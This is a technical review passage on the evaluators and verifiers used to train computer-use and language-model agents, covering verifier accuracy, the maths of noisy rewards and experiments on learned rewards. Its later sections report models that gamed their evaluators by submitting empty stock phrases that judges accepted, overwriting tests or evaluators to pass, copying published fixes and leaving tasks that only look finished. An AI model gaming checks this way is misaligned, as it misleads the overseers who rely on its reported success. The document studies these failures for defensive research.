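Cui and colleagues argue that many tasks are easier to verify than to carry out. Buying a book takes many steps, for example, but checking the purchase only requires looking at the order page. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a "success rate" of 55.9% as the agent on *OSWorld-Verified* and 83.1% as the verifier.

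The first percentage is the share of tasks that the agent completed, according to the benchmark's checks, and the second is the share of VAGEN's verdicts on those attempts that matched the checks. An agent that does nothing useful completes almost no tasks, whereas a verifier that accepts everything would match the checks on 55.9% of the attempts. The 27-point gap is therefore VAGEN's improvement over accepting every attempt, and doesn't measure how much easier it is to verify a task than to complete it. With a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, VAGEN matched the checks on 85.0% of attempts, but a verifier that rejected everything would have matched them on 77.6%.

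A better test is how many of its own failed attempts the model rejects when it acts as the verifier. The published figures imply that VAGEN accepted about 31% of the attempts that the benchmark's checks had rejected. But Cui and colleagues also had people review the checks' labels. The reviewers found no errors among the accepted attempts, but two annotators agreed that 34 of the roughly 159 rejected attempts were valid. In one, the user wanted a photo named after the mountain it showed, and the check rejected "Mount Huashan.jpg" because it accepted only names such as "Mount Hua.jpg".

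Against the corrected labels, VAGEN's accuracy was 92.9% and its false-positive rate about 11%, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged roughly nine in ten of its own failures. This supports the claim better than the original comparison does, at least for tasks whose result is visible somewhere on the machine. The claim is less likely to hold for questions such as which national park is closest to a given city, because the verifier would have to work out the answer again.

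VAGEN's verdicts were the same in both calculations, so the change of reference alone lowered its false-positive rate from 31% to 11%. That drop is larger than most of the differences between evaluators in the VeriCUA table.

### How much comes from access to the machine

A live judge usually has both more access and a more elaborate procedure than an ordinary VLM judge, and either could explain its better results. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of access and tools by testing the same models with and without them. Its test set includes 104 attempts at office tasks from OSWorld, with labels that people checked. Access and tools raised GPT-5 mini's F1 score from 45% to 76% on slides, from 48% to 72% on text documents and from 64% to 82% on spreadsheets.

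A more capable model without tools can still outscore a weaker one with them. Across the whole benchmark, which also covers web research and databases, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1% without tools, while GPT-5 mini scored 72.4% with them.

VeriCUA's results on recordings support the same conclusion. On the full OSReward set, where it had only the recorded attempts, its accuracy was 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for one call to the same model with a plain prompt. The longer procedure helped on the hard subset, but it raised balanced accuracy only from 65.2% to 68.3%.

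Zhizhou Wang, Yaxi Lu and colleagues (2026) built a different live judge, also called VeriCUA, and trained a small model to choose what to inspect. The judge's verdicts matched OSWorld's checks on 74.1% of attempts when it could use only the recording, and on 82.0% when it could send a second model to look at the machine up to twice. Telling the second model where to look also helped. To check whether a presentation setting was off, the trained judge named the menu that contained it, and the second model found the setting in two steps. When another judge named only the setting, the second model gave up after nine steps.

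The studies disagree about which kind of access helps most. VAGEN's agreement with the checks fell from 83.1% to 79.4% without the mouse and keyboard, but only to 82.0% without shell commands and Python. Code made the larger difference for the Google system, probably because VAGEN can open a menu to find a setting, whereas the Google system's screen tools show only what the agent left on display.

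A verifier that clicks can alter the evidence. If the calendar form is still open, pressing the wrong button could save or discard an unsaved change. Cui and colleagues recommend running verifiers in a sandbox with limited permissions. When they restricted VAGEN to reading, they relied on its prompt and a second model to enforce the restriction. The Google system instead permits only a fixed list of commands, and compares the data it reads before and after.

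### What remains of the contrast

A live judge can check the same database row as a handwritten state check, so whether code or a model does the checking matters less than when the check is chosen. *Veritas* (2026) has a model write each check from the task and the starting state, before it sees any attempt, and applies the same test to every attempt. A live judge chooses its checks after the attempt, so it can adapt them to a solution that nobody foresaw. But it may apply a different test to each of eight attempts at moving Dana's meeting, even though training compares those attempts with one another.

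Live judges therefore vary from run to run, as VLM judges do. Single runs of the Google system over the same saved machines reached a verdict on between 67% and 77% of attempts. A developer can remove much of this variation by saving the checks from one attempt and reusing them for the rest, but these are then ordinary generated checks, including any mistakes the model made in writing them.

They also miss some of the errors that state checks miss. Under the Google system's prompt, the model may require only what the instruction implies. It must check exact counts, so a duplicate of Dana's meeting should fail. But it may not add requirements about anything the instruction never mentions, so the agent that deleted the dentist's appointment would probably pass, and so might the one that cut the meeting to thirty minutes.

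The agent's own account can still influence some live judges. VAGEN's summary leaves out the agent's plans but keeps its descriptions of the screen, which may be wrong. The Google system's rules forbid the verifier from accepting such a description as confirmation that a requirement was met, but they work best when the verifier can reach the stored data. On AndroidWorld, the verifier had full administrator access to the phone. If the result is on a bank's or an airline's server, a live judge can examine only what the application displays.

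## Theory of learning from wrong verdicts

Every evaluator tested so far makes mistakes, so an agent in training will earn rewards for some failed attempts and miss them for some successful ones. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but mistakes caused by behavior the agent can learn can change what it learns.

### The verdict as a noisy channel

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the evaluator as a noisy channel, a line that sometimes flips the signal it carries. Let S be 1 if an attempt truly succeeded and 0 if it failed. Let V be 1 if the evaluator accepts the attempt and 0 if it rejects it. The false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b then describe the evaluator completely:

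```
P(V = 1 | S = 0) = a
P(V = 0 | S = 1) = b

E[V | S] = a + (1 − a − b) S
```

The last line gives the average verdict for each outcome. For a failure it is a, and for a success it is 1 − b. If the agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts, its expected reward is therefore

E[V] = a + (1 − a − b) p

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest, the policy gradient. Provided that a and b are the same for every attempt with a given outcome, they don't depend on the parameters, so

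∇E[V] = (1 − a − b) ∇p

The noisy gradient has the same direction as the true one, but its length is multiplied by 1 − a − b. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J, which equals recall minus the false-positive rate.

The simple VLM judge that the Google team tested on OSWorld had a false-positive rate of 0.279 and a recall of 0.75. Its false-negative rate, b, is therefore 0.25, and J, its recall minus its false-positive rate, is 0.471. If the agent's true success rate rises by 10 percentage points, its average reward rises by only 4.7 points.

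When J is 0, the evaluator accepts successes and failures at the same rate, and its verdicts give training no direction on average. This is true of a coin toss and of a program that always answers "fail". When J is negative, training pushes the agent towards failure. For example, the calendar check with the forgotten time-zone conversion rejects every meeting at 3 pm, so b is 1, and accepts meetings at 11 am, so a is above 0. J is then −a, and the agent learns to move the meeting to 11 am.

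### A test with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same rule for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training method that uses the earlier formula for A_i. They tested it on Python programming problems. They treated unit-test verdicts as correct, flipped some at random, and trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, for 1,410 updates with eight attempts per problem. The table shows average accuracy on new problems over five runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.8%.

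| a | b | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of J predicted the direction each time. The collapse at J = −0.1 was surprisingly fast for so small a value. Rad and colleagues think the failing model may have written longer answers, which their software cut off and scored 0, adding wrong rejections.

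Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with perfect verdicts. Noise would only slow training, which would need roughly twice as many updates at a J of 0.5. They acknowledge that the runs were too short to test this. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes the opposite, that wrong rewards lead to a strictly worse policy.

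Part of the conflict comes from the term that holds the policy near a reference model, which Rad and colleagues leave out of their main result. A simple calculation without group normalisation shows its effect. If β is the strength of that term and the reference model succeeds with probability p₀, the best trade-off is a success rate p* with

p* / (1 − p*) = e^(J/β) × p₀ / (1 − p₀)

For p₀ = 0.2 and β = 0.25, the formula gives a final success rate of 93% with perfect verdicts and 62% with the VLM judge's J of 0.471. Longer training would not close this gap. But β is often much smaller: Cai and colleagues use 0.001, at which the formula gives almost 100% in both cases. A lower final score is then more likely to come from a limited number of updates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points to both causes. It adds that the experiments in *Noise-corrected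 GRPO*, where random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, also left out the usual limit on the size of an update.

### Why weak agents and hard tasks suffer most

As with the calendar attempts counted earlier, a weaker agent lowers the evaluator's precision. Among accepted attempts, the ratio of successes to failures is

p (1 − b) : (1 − p) a

If an agent succeeds on 20 of 100 attempts, the VLM judge accepts 15 of the successes and about 22 of the 80 failures, so only 40% of the rewarded attempts are real successes. If the agent succeeds on 60 of 100, the judge accepts 45 of the successes and 11 of the 40 failures, so 80% of the rewarded attempts are real successes.

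The next table applies the same formula to error rates from earlier comparisons. Those comparisons used different attempts, so the rows aren't a ranking.

| Evaluator | a | b | J | Precision at 20% success | Precision at 60% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple VLM judge, OSWorld | 0.279 | 0.250 | 0.47 | 40% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, OSReward | 0.310 | 0.032 | 0.66 | 44% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2, OSReward | 0.078 | 0.270 | 0.65 | 70% | 93% |
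| Claude Opus 4.8, OSReward | 0.111 | 0.089 | 0.80 | 67% | 92% |
| Web benchmarks' own rules | 0.039 | 0.441 | 0.52 | 78% | 96% |

On the hard subset of OSReward, J falls to 0.08 for GPT-4o and to almost exactly 0 for Qwen3-VL-30B.

Under the constant-rate assumption, training still favours success at a precision of 40%, because 40% of the agent's rewarded attempts are successes, compared with 20% of all its attempts. The wrong verdicts harm training by adding noise to the rewards.

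When all eight attempts in a group fail, correct verdicts produce no update. But a judge with a false-positive rate of 0.279 has a 93% chance of accepting at least one of them and rejecting at least one. Training then reinforces some failures at the expense of others, which teaches the agent nothing about success. If the agent succeeds at a task 2% of the time, 85% of its groups contain no success, so about 79% of its groups produce an update that is pure noise. At a 60% success rate, fewer than one group in a thousand does. These random updates cancel out over many groups, but the agent needs far more attempts to learn from the signal that remains.

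Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that fits this account. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye flipped every reward in some groups. If a group's eight verdicts were equal before the flip, they were still equal afterward, so the group still produced no push. Flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the result with correct verdicts. Flipping only 10% of individual attempts, which breaks up uniform groups, lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

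Dividing by the standard deviation also helps explain why false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J of 0.3. Rewards are rarer with false negatives than with false positives, and a rare reward gets a larger A_i. For an agent that succeeds 12.8% of the time, an exact calculation with groups of eight shows that the average A_i is higher for a success than for a failure by 0.75 with false negatives only and by 0.60 with false positives only. Rad and colleagues instead explain the difference with their formula for the last stage of training, when few errors remain. But that formula predicts faster progress for the run with no false negatives, which did worse, and no run came near that stage.

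### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows a and b, the equation for E[V | S] can be solved for S. This gives a corrected reward:

corrected reward = (V − a) / (1 − a − b)

With the VLM judge's rates, an accepted attempt gets a reward of 1.53 and a rejected one gets −0.59. The average reward is 0.75 × 1.53 − 0.25 × 0.59 ≈ 1 for a true success and 0.279 × 1.53 − 0.721 × 0.59 ≈ 0 for a failure. Individual rewards are still wrong, and the two possible values are now 2.1 apart instead of 1. As J approaches 0, that distance grows without limit, and so does the effect of a small error in estimating a or b.

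In GRPO, however, the correction does not change the advantages. It subtracts the same constant from every reward in a group and divides by the same number. GRPO then subtracts the mean, which removes the constant, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the scale. In the earlier example with two accepted attempts out of eight, A_i stays at +1.73 for the accepted attempts and −0.58 for the rejected ones. Cai and colleagues note this and apply their corrections in place of the group normalisation.

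The correction can still matter in four situations:

- Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. The factor 1/J then survives, so a task on which the judge is poor counts as much as one on which it is good.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) compares each reward with a second model's prediction instead of a group mean. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, apply the correction this way, with error rates estimated separately for macOS, Windows and Linux.
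- If different judges score attempts in the same group, each needs its own correction, and these don't cancel.
- A developer can estimate the agent's true success rate from the share of attempts the judge accepts. An acceptance rate of 37.3% becomes (0.373 − 0.279) / 0.471, or 20%.

In each case the developer needs estimates of the error rates that stay accurate. Sumyk and Kosovan warn that the rates may differ between applications and change as the agent improves and reaches new screens.

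### A correction that needs one error rate

Cai and colleagues' second method, forward correction, uses only b. It multiplies the update from each accepted attempt by b and from each rejected attempt by b − 1. If b = 0.25, these weights are +0.25 and −0.75. The average weight for a true success is then 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. The average weight for a failure is −J, so on average the method learns by making failures less likely. The method also avoids dividing by a small number.

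Cai and colleagues estimated b while training on mathematics problems by sending a random tenth of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model for a second opinion. If the checker accepts 400 answers and rejects 600, and the model overturns 10 of the 60 rejections it rechecks, then about 100 of the 600 rejections are wrong. The estimate of b is then 100 / (100 + 400), or 20%. This assumes that all 400 accepted answers are right, which is reasonable for a strict checker but not for a lenient judge. For the VLM judge and an agent with a 20% success rate, the formula would give 12% instead of 25%, even if every second opinion were correct.

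Across four models, forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Using the second opinions only to overturn rejections lowered accuracy for three of the four, possibly because the small model also overturned some correct rejections.

The theory doesn't fully explain the gains. The two weights equal V − (1 − b), so they differ from the raw verdict V only by a constant, which doesn't affect the expected gradient. Cai and colleagues attribute the difference in results to finite groups and to the other terms in the update. Their corrected runs also dropped group normalisation, which the uncorrected runs kept, so the comparison changes two things. A run with raw verdicts and no group normalisation would separate their effects.

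### When errors depend on how the attempt looks

The theory so far covers an evaluator that is equally likely to accept any failed attempt, but VLM judges are more likely to accept a false success than other failed attempts. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt succeeded, and systematic if it also depends on some feature of the attempt. They call a false positive exploitable if the agent can produce that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

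Suppose that an agent makes two kinds of attempt. In honest attempts, it works through the task and succeeds 40% of the time. The judge accepts 27.9% of the failures and 75% of the successes, as before, or 47% of these attempts overall. In the other kind, the agent only makes the task look finished: it fills in the form, leaves it on the screen and reports success. These attempts succeed 10% of the time, but the judge accepts 60% of the failures and 90% of the successes, or 63% overall.

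If x is the share of attempts that merely look finished, the expected reward is

E[V] = 0.47 (1 − x) + 0.63 x

As x increases, the reward rises but true success, which is 0.40 (1 − x) + 0.10 x, falls. The next table shows the agent at increasing values of x.

| Attempts that merely look finished | Judge accepts | True success | a over all attempts | b over all attempts | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
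| 10% | 48% | 37% | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 55% | 25% | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 61% | 13% | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 63% | 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

J stays positive throughout, although the agent loses almost three quarters of its success rate. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change over time and state that the sign of J still gives the direction at each moment. That rule fails in this example because the error rates differ between kinds of attempt at the same moment. A developer who measured J before or during training would conclude that the judge was informative.

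The standard correction doesn't help, because it uses one a and one b for all attempts. It adjusts the rewards for both kinds by the same formula, so the kind with the higher acceptance rate still gets the higher reward. Using separate rates for each kind would recover the true values, 0.40 and 0.10. But a developer who could tell the two kinds apart automatically could build that test into the judge.

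Cai and colleagues show that the problem adds a term to the expected gradient update. This term is the covariance, among attempts with the same true outcome, between the judge's errors and the direction that makes an attempt more likely. It is 0 when errors are random. They also tested their methods on errors that depended on an answer's format, with b at 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. But a was 0.2 for every format, so the model could not get wrong answers accepted more often by switching formats. Gupta and Joshi find that nobody has tested either correction against exploitable false positives.

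Whether an agent falls into this trap depends on how good its honest attempts are, which training can also improve. Their acceptance rate is 0.279 + 0.471p, which passes 63% when p reaches about 75%. Above that level, honest attempts earn more reward. An agent that starts there on an easy task is safe from this particular error, but a weak agent on a hard task may abandon honest attempts before they become good enough.

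The agent must also make the wrongly rewarded kind of attempt at least occasionally, since training can only reinforce attempts that occur. Gupta and Joshi report arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues that support both conditions. Training with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" left accuracy at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct verdicts. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because honest answers earned more reward. The loss of accuracy depended on the extra reward from using the feature multiplied by how often the model used it at the start.

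Gupta and Joshi report that there is still no general theory of exploitable errors in GRPO. The two-kind example shows that the trap exists, but not how quickly a real agent will find it.

### A state check with a blind spot

A state check errs consistently rather than at random. The calendar check, for example, accepts every meeting that the agent has shortened by dragging its top edge, so its false-positive rate, a, depends on what the agent does. If 2% of failures are shortened meetings and the check catches all other failures, a is 0.02. It rises to 1 if training makes the agent shorten every meeting, even though the check's code is unchanged.

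Suppose that the agent tries two methods. Dragging the whole meeting puts it at 3 pm 70% of the time, and dragging the top edge puts the start at 3 pm 90% of the time, perhaps because the edge snaps to the hour. The check accepts both results, but only the first is correct. Because the second method earns reward more often, the agent shifts to it, and the reward rises towards 90% while true success falls to 0.

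An agent can also learn a wrong method when the check accepts it just as often as the right one. Rad and colleagues find that, among several answers that all earn the reward, their idealised version of GRPO settles on the one that was most common at the start. That answer appears in more rewarded attempts than any other, so it gets the most reinforcement. They derive this for correct answers, but the update uses only the verdicts, so the result should also apply to wrong answers that the check accepts. Suppose an agent begins by dragging the edge in 30% of attempts and the whole meeting in 20%, and the check always accepts both and rejects everything else. Under this model, the agent will end up always dragging the edge.

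Wrong rejections also affect what the agent learns, but they usually do less harm than wrong acceptances. If a check rejects correct formulas that don't begin with TEXT, the agent will learn to begin them with TEXT. In another of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected English answers and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

Gupta and Joshi review studies of real checks with both harmless and harmful blind spots. Zhang trained a model on programming problems whose tests accepted some wrong programs. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20, and wrong acceptances didn't become more common over 800 updates. Helff and colleagues studied logic puzzles in which a fixed checker tested only the predicted labels. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of working out the rule behind them. One model did this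 on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Listing labels works across puzzles, whereas the gaps in Zhang's tests may have had too little in common for the model to learn one way of exploiting them.

Averaging several runs of a VLM judge reduces only random errors, which change from one run to the next. The average will still be too high for attempts that look finished but aren't. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the agent's own attempts at the start and end of training. It would also help to measure true success on those attempts, because in the two-kind example J was still 0.30 when success had fallen to 10%.

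## Experiments on learned rewards in language models

An agent's reward can rise while its true success falls, as in the example of attempts that only look finished. Researchers first measured this effect closely in chatbots. Developers train a chatbot partly with a *reward model*, a language model that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The reward model scores each response, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to write responses that score higher. A VLM judge similarly scores a computer-use agent's attempts, so experiments on reward models may help predict how judges behave in training.

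### A gold model in place of people

Asking people for their opinion at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model compared pairs of responses, and smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned to imitate its choices from 90,000 comparisons. The researchers then trained a chatbot to raise its score from a proxy, and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

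The proxy's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. Training beyond that peak is *overoptimisation*: the reward still goes up while the quality it should measure goes down. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted the gold score:

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. Researchers calculate the divergence by sampling responses from the trained policy, dividing each one's probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

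The gold score peaks where the slope, α − β log d − β, is zero:

```
log d* = α/β − 1
R(d*)  = β d*
```

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at d = 2.7, a divergence of 7.4. There, the policy is about 1,600 times as likely to produce a typical response as it was at the start. If a slightly better proxy lowers β to 0.4, the peak moves out to a divergence of 20 and the best gain rises from 1.36 to 1.79, so the policy can be trained much further before the gain starts to fall.

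Larger proxies had a lower β, while α stayed nearly constant. Training the proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

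Independent random errors would not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. The gold score then rises by an average of half a point for each extra point of proxy score, so it rises more slowly than the proxy score but never drops. Some other kind of error must cause the decline, such as one that grows as the policy moves away from the responses the proxy was trained on.

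Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the amount of data matters. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min(log M, K)

Moving further from the starting policy therefore helps only until K reaches about log M. Adding data also has diminishing returns. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by about 11%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule by selecting the best of many responses and by reweighting the policy's probabilities, but not with reinforcement learning.

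### Judges that compare answers with a key

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), Huang, Zeng and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with answer keys, and varied the verifier that compared the model's answers with the key. Rules written in code had over 99% precision, but on average they accepted only 86% of correct answers. Such rules may reject "180 minutes", for example, when the key has "3 hours". To recover these answers, the researchers had a small language model recheck every answer the rules rejected.

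| Source of the reward | Best average score on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 41.0% |
| Rules alone | 55.0% |
| Rules, then an off-the-shelf 1.5B model | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6% |

On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the small model's precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But the fine-tuned version did worse in training. At each checkpoint, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions, a task on which it agreed closely with people (κ = 0.93). After about 450 iterations, the fine-tuned verifier's reward jumped, but GPT-4o's score did not. Towards the end of the run, GPT-4o's score fell steeply.

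The policy had learned to submit nearly empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted. This is *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns high reward by exploiting the evaluator instead of doing the task. Most of the damage does not appear in the table, which gives the best checkpoint from each run. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the highest training reward could have chosen one of the worst.

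Checking answers against the rules first did not protect the reward from exploitation. Nearly every wrong answer fails the rules and goes on to the model, so the policy can still earn reward for any wrong answer the model accepts.

The policy did not exploit the off-the-shelf model during training, although in a separate test with 471 problems that model accepted 24% of nearly empty answers, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned version. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to find these errors. They had more success with xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in each of the six main categories of attack. In the training run they describe, which used a 7B policy, the verifier's reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score and the policy did not collapse.

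*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also compares policies trained with rule-based and model-based verifiers, and finds that a strong model-based verifier matters most when answers are hard to check. A developer may therefore accept some risk that the policy will exploit the verifier to stop good work from being rejected.

### Empty answers that judges accept

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that failed completely. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions from several subjects. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, received each question, the policy's response and the correct answer. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while the divergence from the starting policy surged. On 5,000 separate questions, 94% of the trained policy's replies were the same stock phrase that might introduce a solution,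 with no solution after it. The judge marked about 90% of the replies as correct.

The researchers then gave ten such content-free replies to other judges, using questions from five datasets. They also measured how well most of the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers.

| Judge | Agreement with people (κ) | Content-free replies accepted, average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
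| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.90 | 0.1% | 2.9% |

How often a judge agreed with people on ordinary answers poorly predicted how well it rejected empty replies. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more often than Qwen2.5-7B did, but it accepted five times as many empty replies. A test set of normal attempts contains few such replies, so a judge can do well on it despite this weakness.

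Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare their own solution with the key, ignoring the reply. Their suspicion is supported by a test in which removing the question from the prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's false-positive rate on school mathematics from 88% to 0%. The rate fell only from 62% to 50% on general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer. Huang and colleagues added the question to the prompt when they used fine-tuned verifiers, so the prompt may have contributed to those verifiers' failure along with the fine-tuning.

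The two studies also got different results for the same model. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 0.4% of nearly empty answers, far below the rates in the table above. They used different problems, prompts and test answers, so whether a judge accepts such answers seems to depend on the whole set-up as well as the model. More reasoning does not reliably help. When Zhao and colleagues asked for written reasoning and took a majority of five verdicts, the average rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B.

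Zhao and colleagues' remedy is Master-RM-7B, in the last row. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 160,000 labelled answers, plus 20,000 opening sentences from solutions, with each of those sentences labelled as wrong. The model resisted the ten replies without losing accuracy on ordinary answers. They do not report training a policy against it, so they do not show whether a policy would find a different weakness.

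Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu that tested a similar remedy during training. In the first 10 runs on mathematics problems, which used a judge that answered yes or no, 5 collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly onto empty answers. The researchers searched for short strings that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. In ten new runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the runs collapsed. But a new search found other strings that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9–31% of the time, and a more capable policy might find such weaknesses during training.

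An answer key makes these failures easy to confirm. Without one, researchers have to rely on a second evaluator, which the policy may also fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) repeats the design of Gao and colleagues on open-ended tasks, with prompted or trained language models as judges and a stronger judge as the gold standard. The gold scores of policies trained with ordinary judges again rose and then fell. Policies trained with judges that reason before answering reached very high gold scores, but according to Gupta and Joshi, these policies had learned to produce outputs that fooled the gold judge as well.

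### Exploited rewards in code

Replacing the judge with code does not prevent reward hacking. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues built *Countdown-Code* (2026) to measure it exactly. The model must combine some numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its solution in one file and can also edit a second file that holds the test. The reward is 1 if the test passes, and the true score is 1 if the expression is correct. Any attempt with a reward of 1 and a true score of 0 is therefore a hack.

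Before reinforcement learning, Gupta and Joshi trained six models to imitate recorded solutions. Only 1.2% of these solutions contained cheating, but two of the six models began to cheat within 100 training steps, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation stage, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance stalled. At its peak, cheating reached 80–90% of attempts. Removing the recorded solutions that failed the true test eliminated the cheating that models learned from them, but it could not stop a model from discovering the method on its own.

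A second experiment in their survey, by Wu and Tang, used ordinary programming problems with an evaluator that the model being trained could overwrite. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, came to cheat in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Wu and Tang then identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and they reduced the credit for attempts that showed it. Cheating fell to 24.9% of attempts, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%.

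Keeping the tests out of the agent's reach closes that route but may leave others open. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) investigates tasks that developers make from real software projects. They return a project to its state before a bug was fixed, ask the agent to fix the bug, and run hidden tests on the result. They usually copy the whole project, so the environment can still contain the published fix, which an agent may recover instead of writing its own. The test results are then correct, but training rewards the agent for finding the answer rather than for programming.

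Tests can also accept code that doesn't work. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which an automated attacker, allowed several tries, found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. In another study they review, 13 leading models did tool-use tasks graded by scripts and exploited the scripts in 0% to 22.3% of cases. Hardening the environments cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success. That result comes from evaluating models, not from training them against the hardened scripts.

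### How far VLM judges resemble reward models

VLM judges make errors similar to those behind these failures. The text judges accepted replies that looked like the start of a solution, and judges in OSReward often accepted failed attempts with a convincing written record. In both cases, the policy writes the text that misleads the judge, so training can reinforce wording that gets failed attempts accepted.

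Policies do not find every such error. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examines which weaknesses reported in earlier studies policies find, with the aim of screening a judge before training. An agent that already ends most attempts with a confident claim of success would need little exploration to discover that the judge rewards such claims.

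The curve from Gao and colleagues is a less useful guide, because a developer cannot use it to determine a safe amount of training against a VLM judge. The curve describes a gradual decline, and its peak shifts predictably with the size of the proxy. Failures with yes-or-no judges were more sudden and depended partly on luck, since only half of the runs against the same judge collapsed.

Prompted judges also differ from reward models in where their errors come from. A reward model learns its errors from a limited set of comparisons, so developers can improve it by adding more. To improve a prompted judge, they have to change the prompt, the evidence or the model. This difference disappears once developers fine-tune the judge, as they did with OS-Shepherd and ExeVRM. Prompted judges can still fail, as the Qwen2.5-72B judge did when it rewarded empty replies.

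A more promising difference is that the judge of a software task decides a matter of fact. Dana's meeting is at 3 pm or it isn't, whereas a chatbot's response can always score slightly higher with a reward model. An agent that reliably completes a task therefore gains little by misleading a yes-or-no judge, though it still has an incentive to do so on tasks it usually fails. However, policies exploited the mathematics judges even though those judges also decided a matter of fact and were given the correct answer, which a VLM judge normally doesn't have.

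The VLM judge is better protected in one respect than a judge of mathematics answers, which assesses only text that the policy wrote. A computer-use agent writes its reasoning and closing message, but the software produces the screenshots. If the agent does nothing, the screenshots show an unchanged calendar, which a careful judge should notice. The protection is weaker when the agent can leave a misleading screen, such as a completed form that it never saved.

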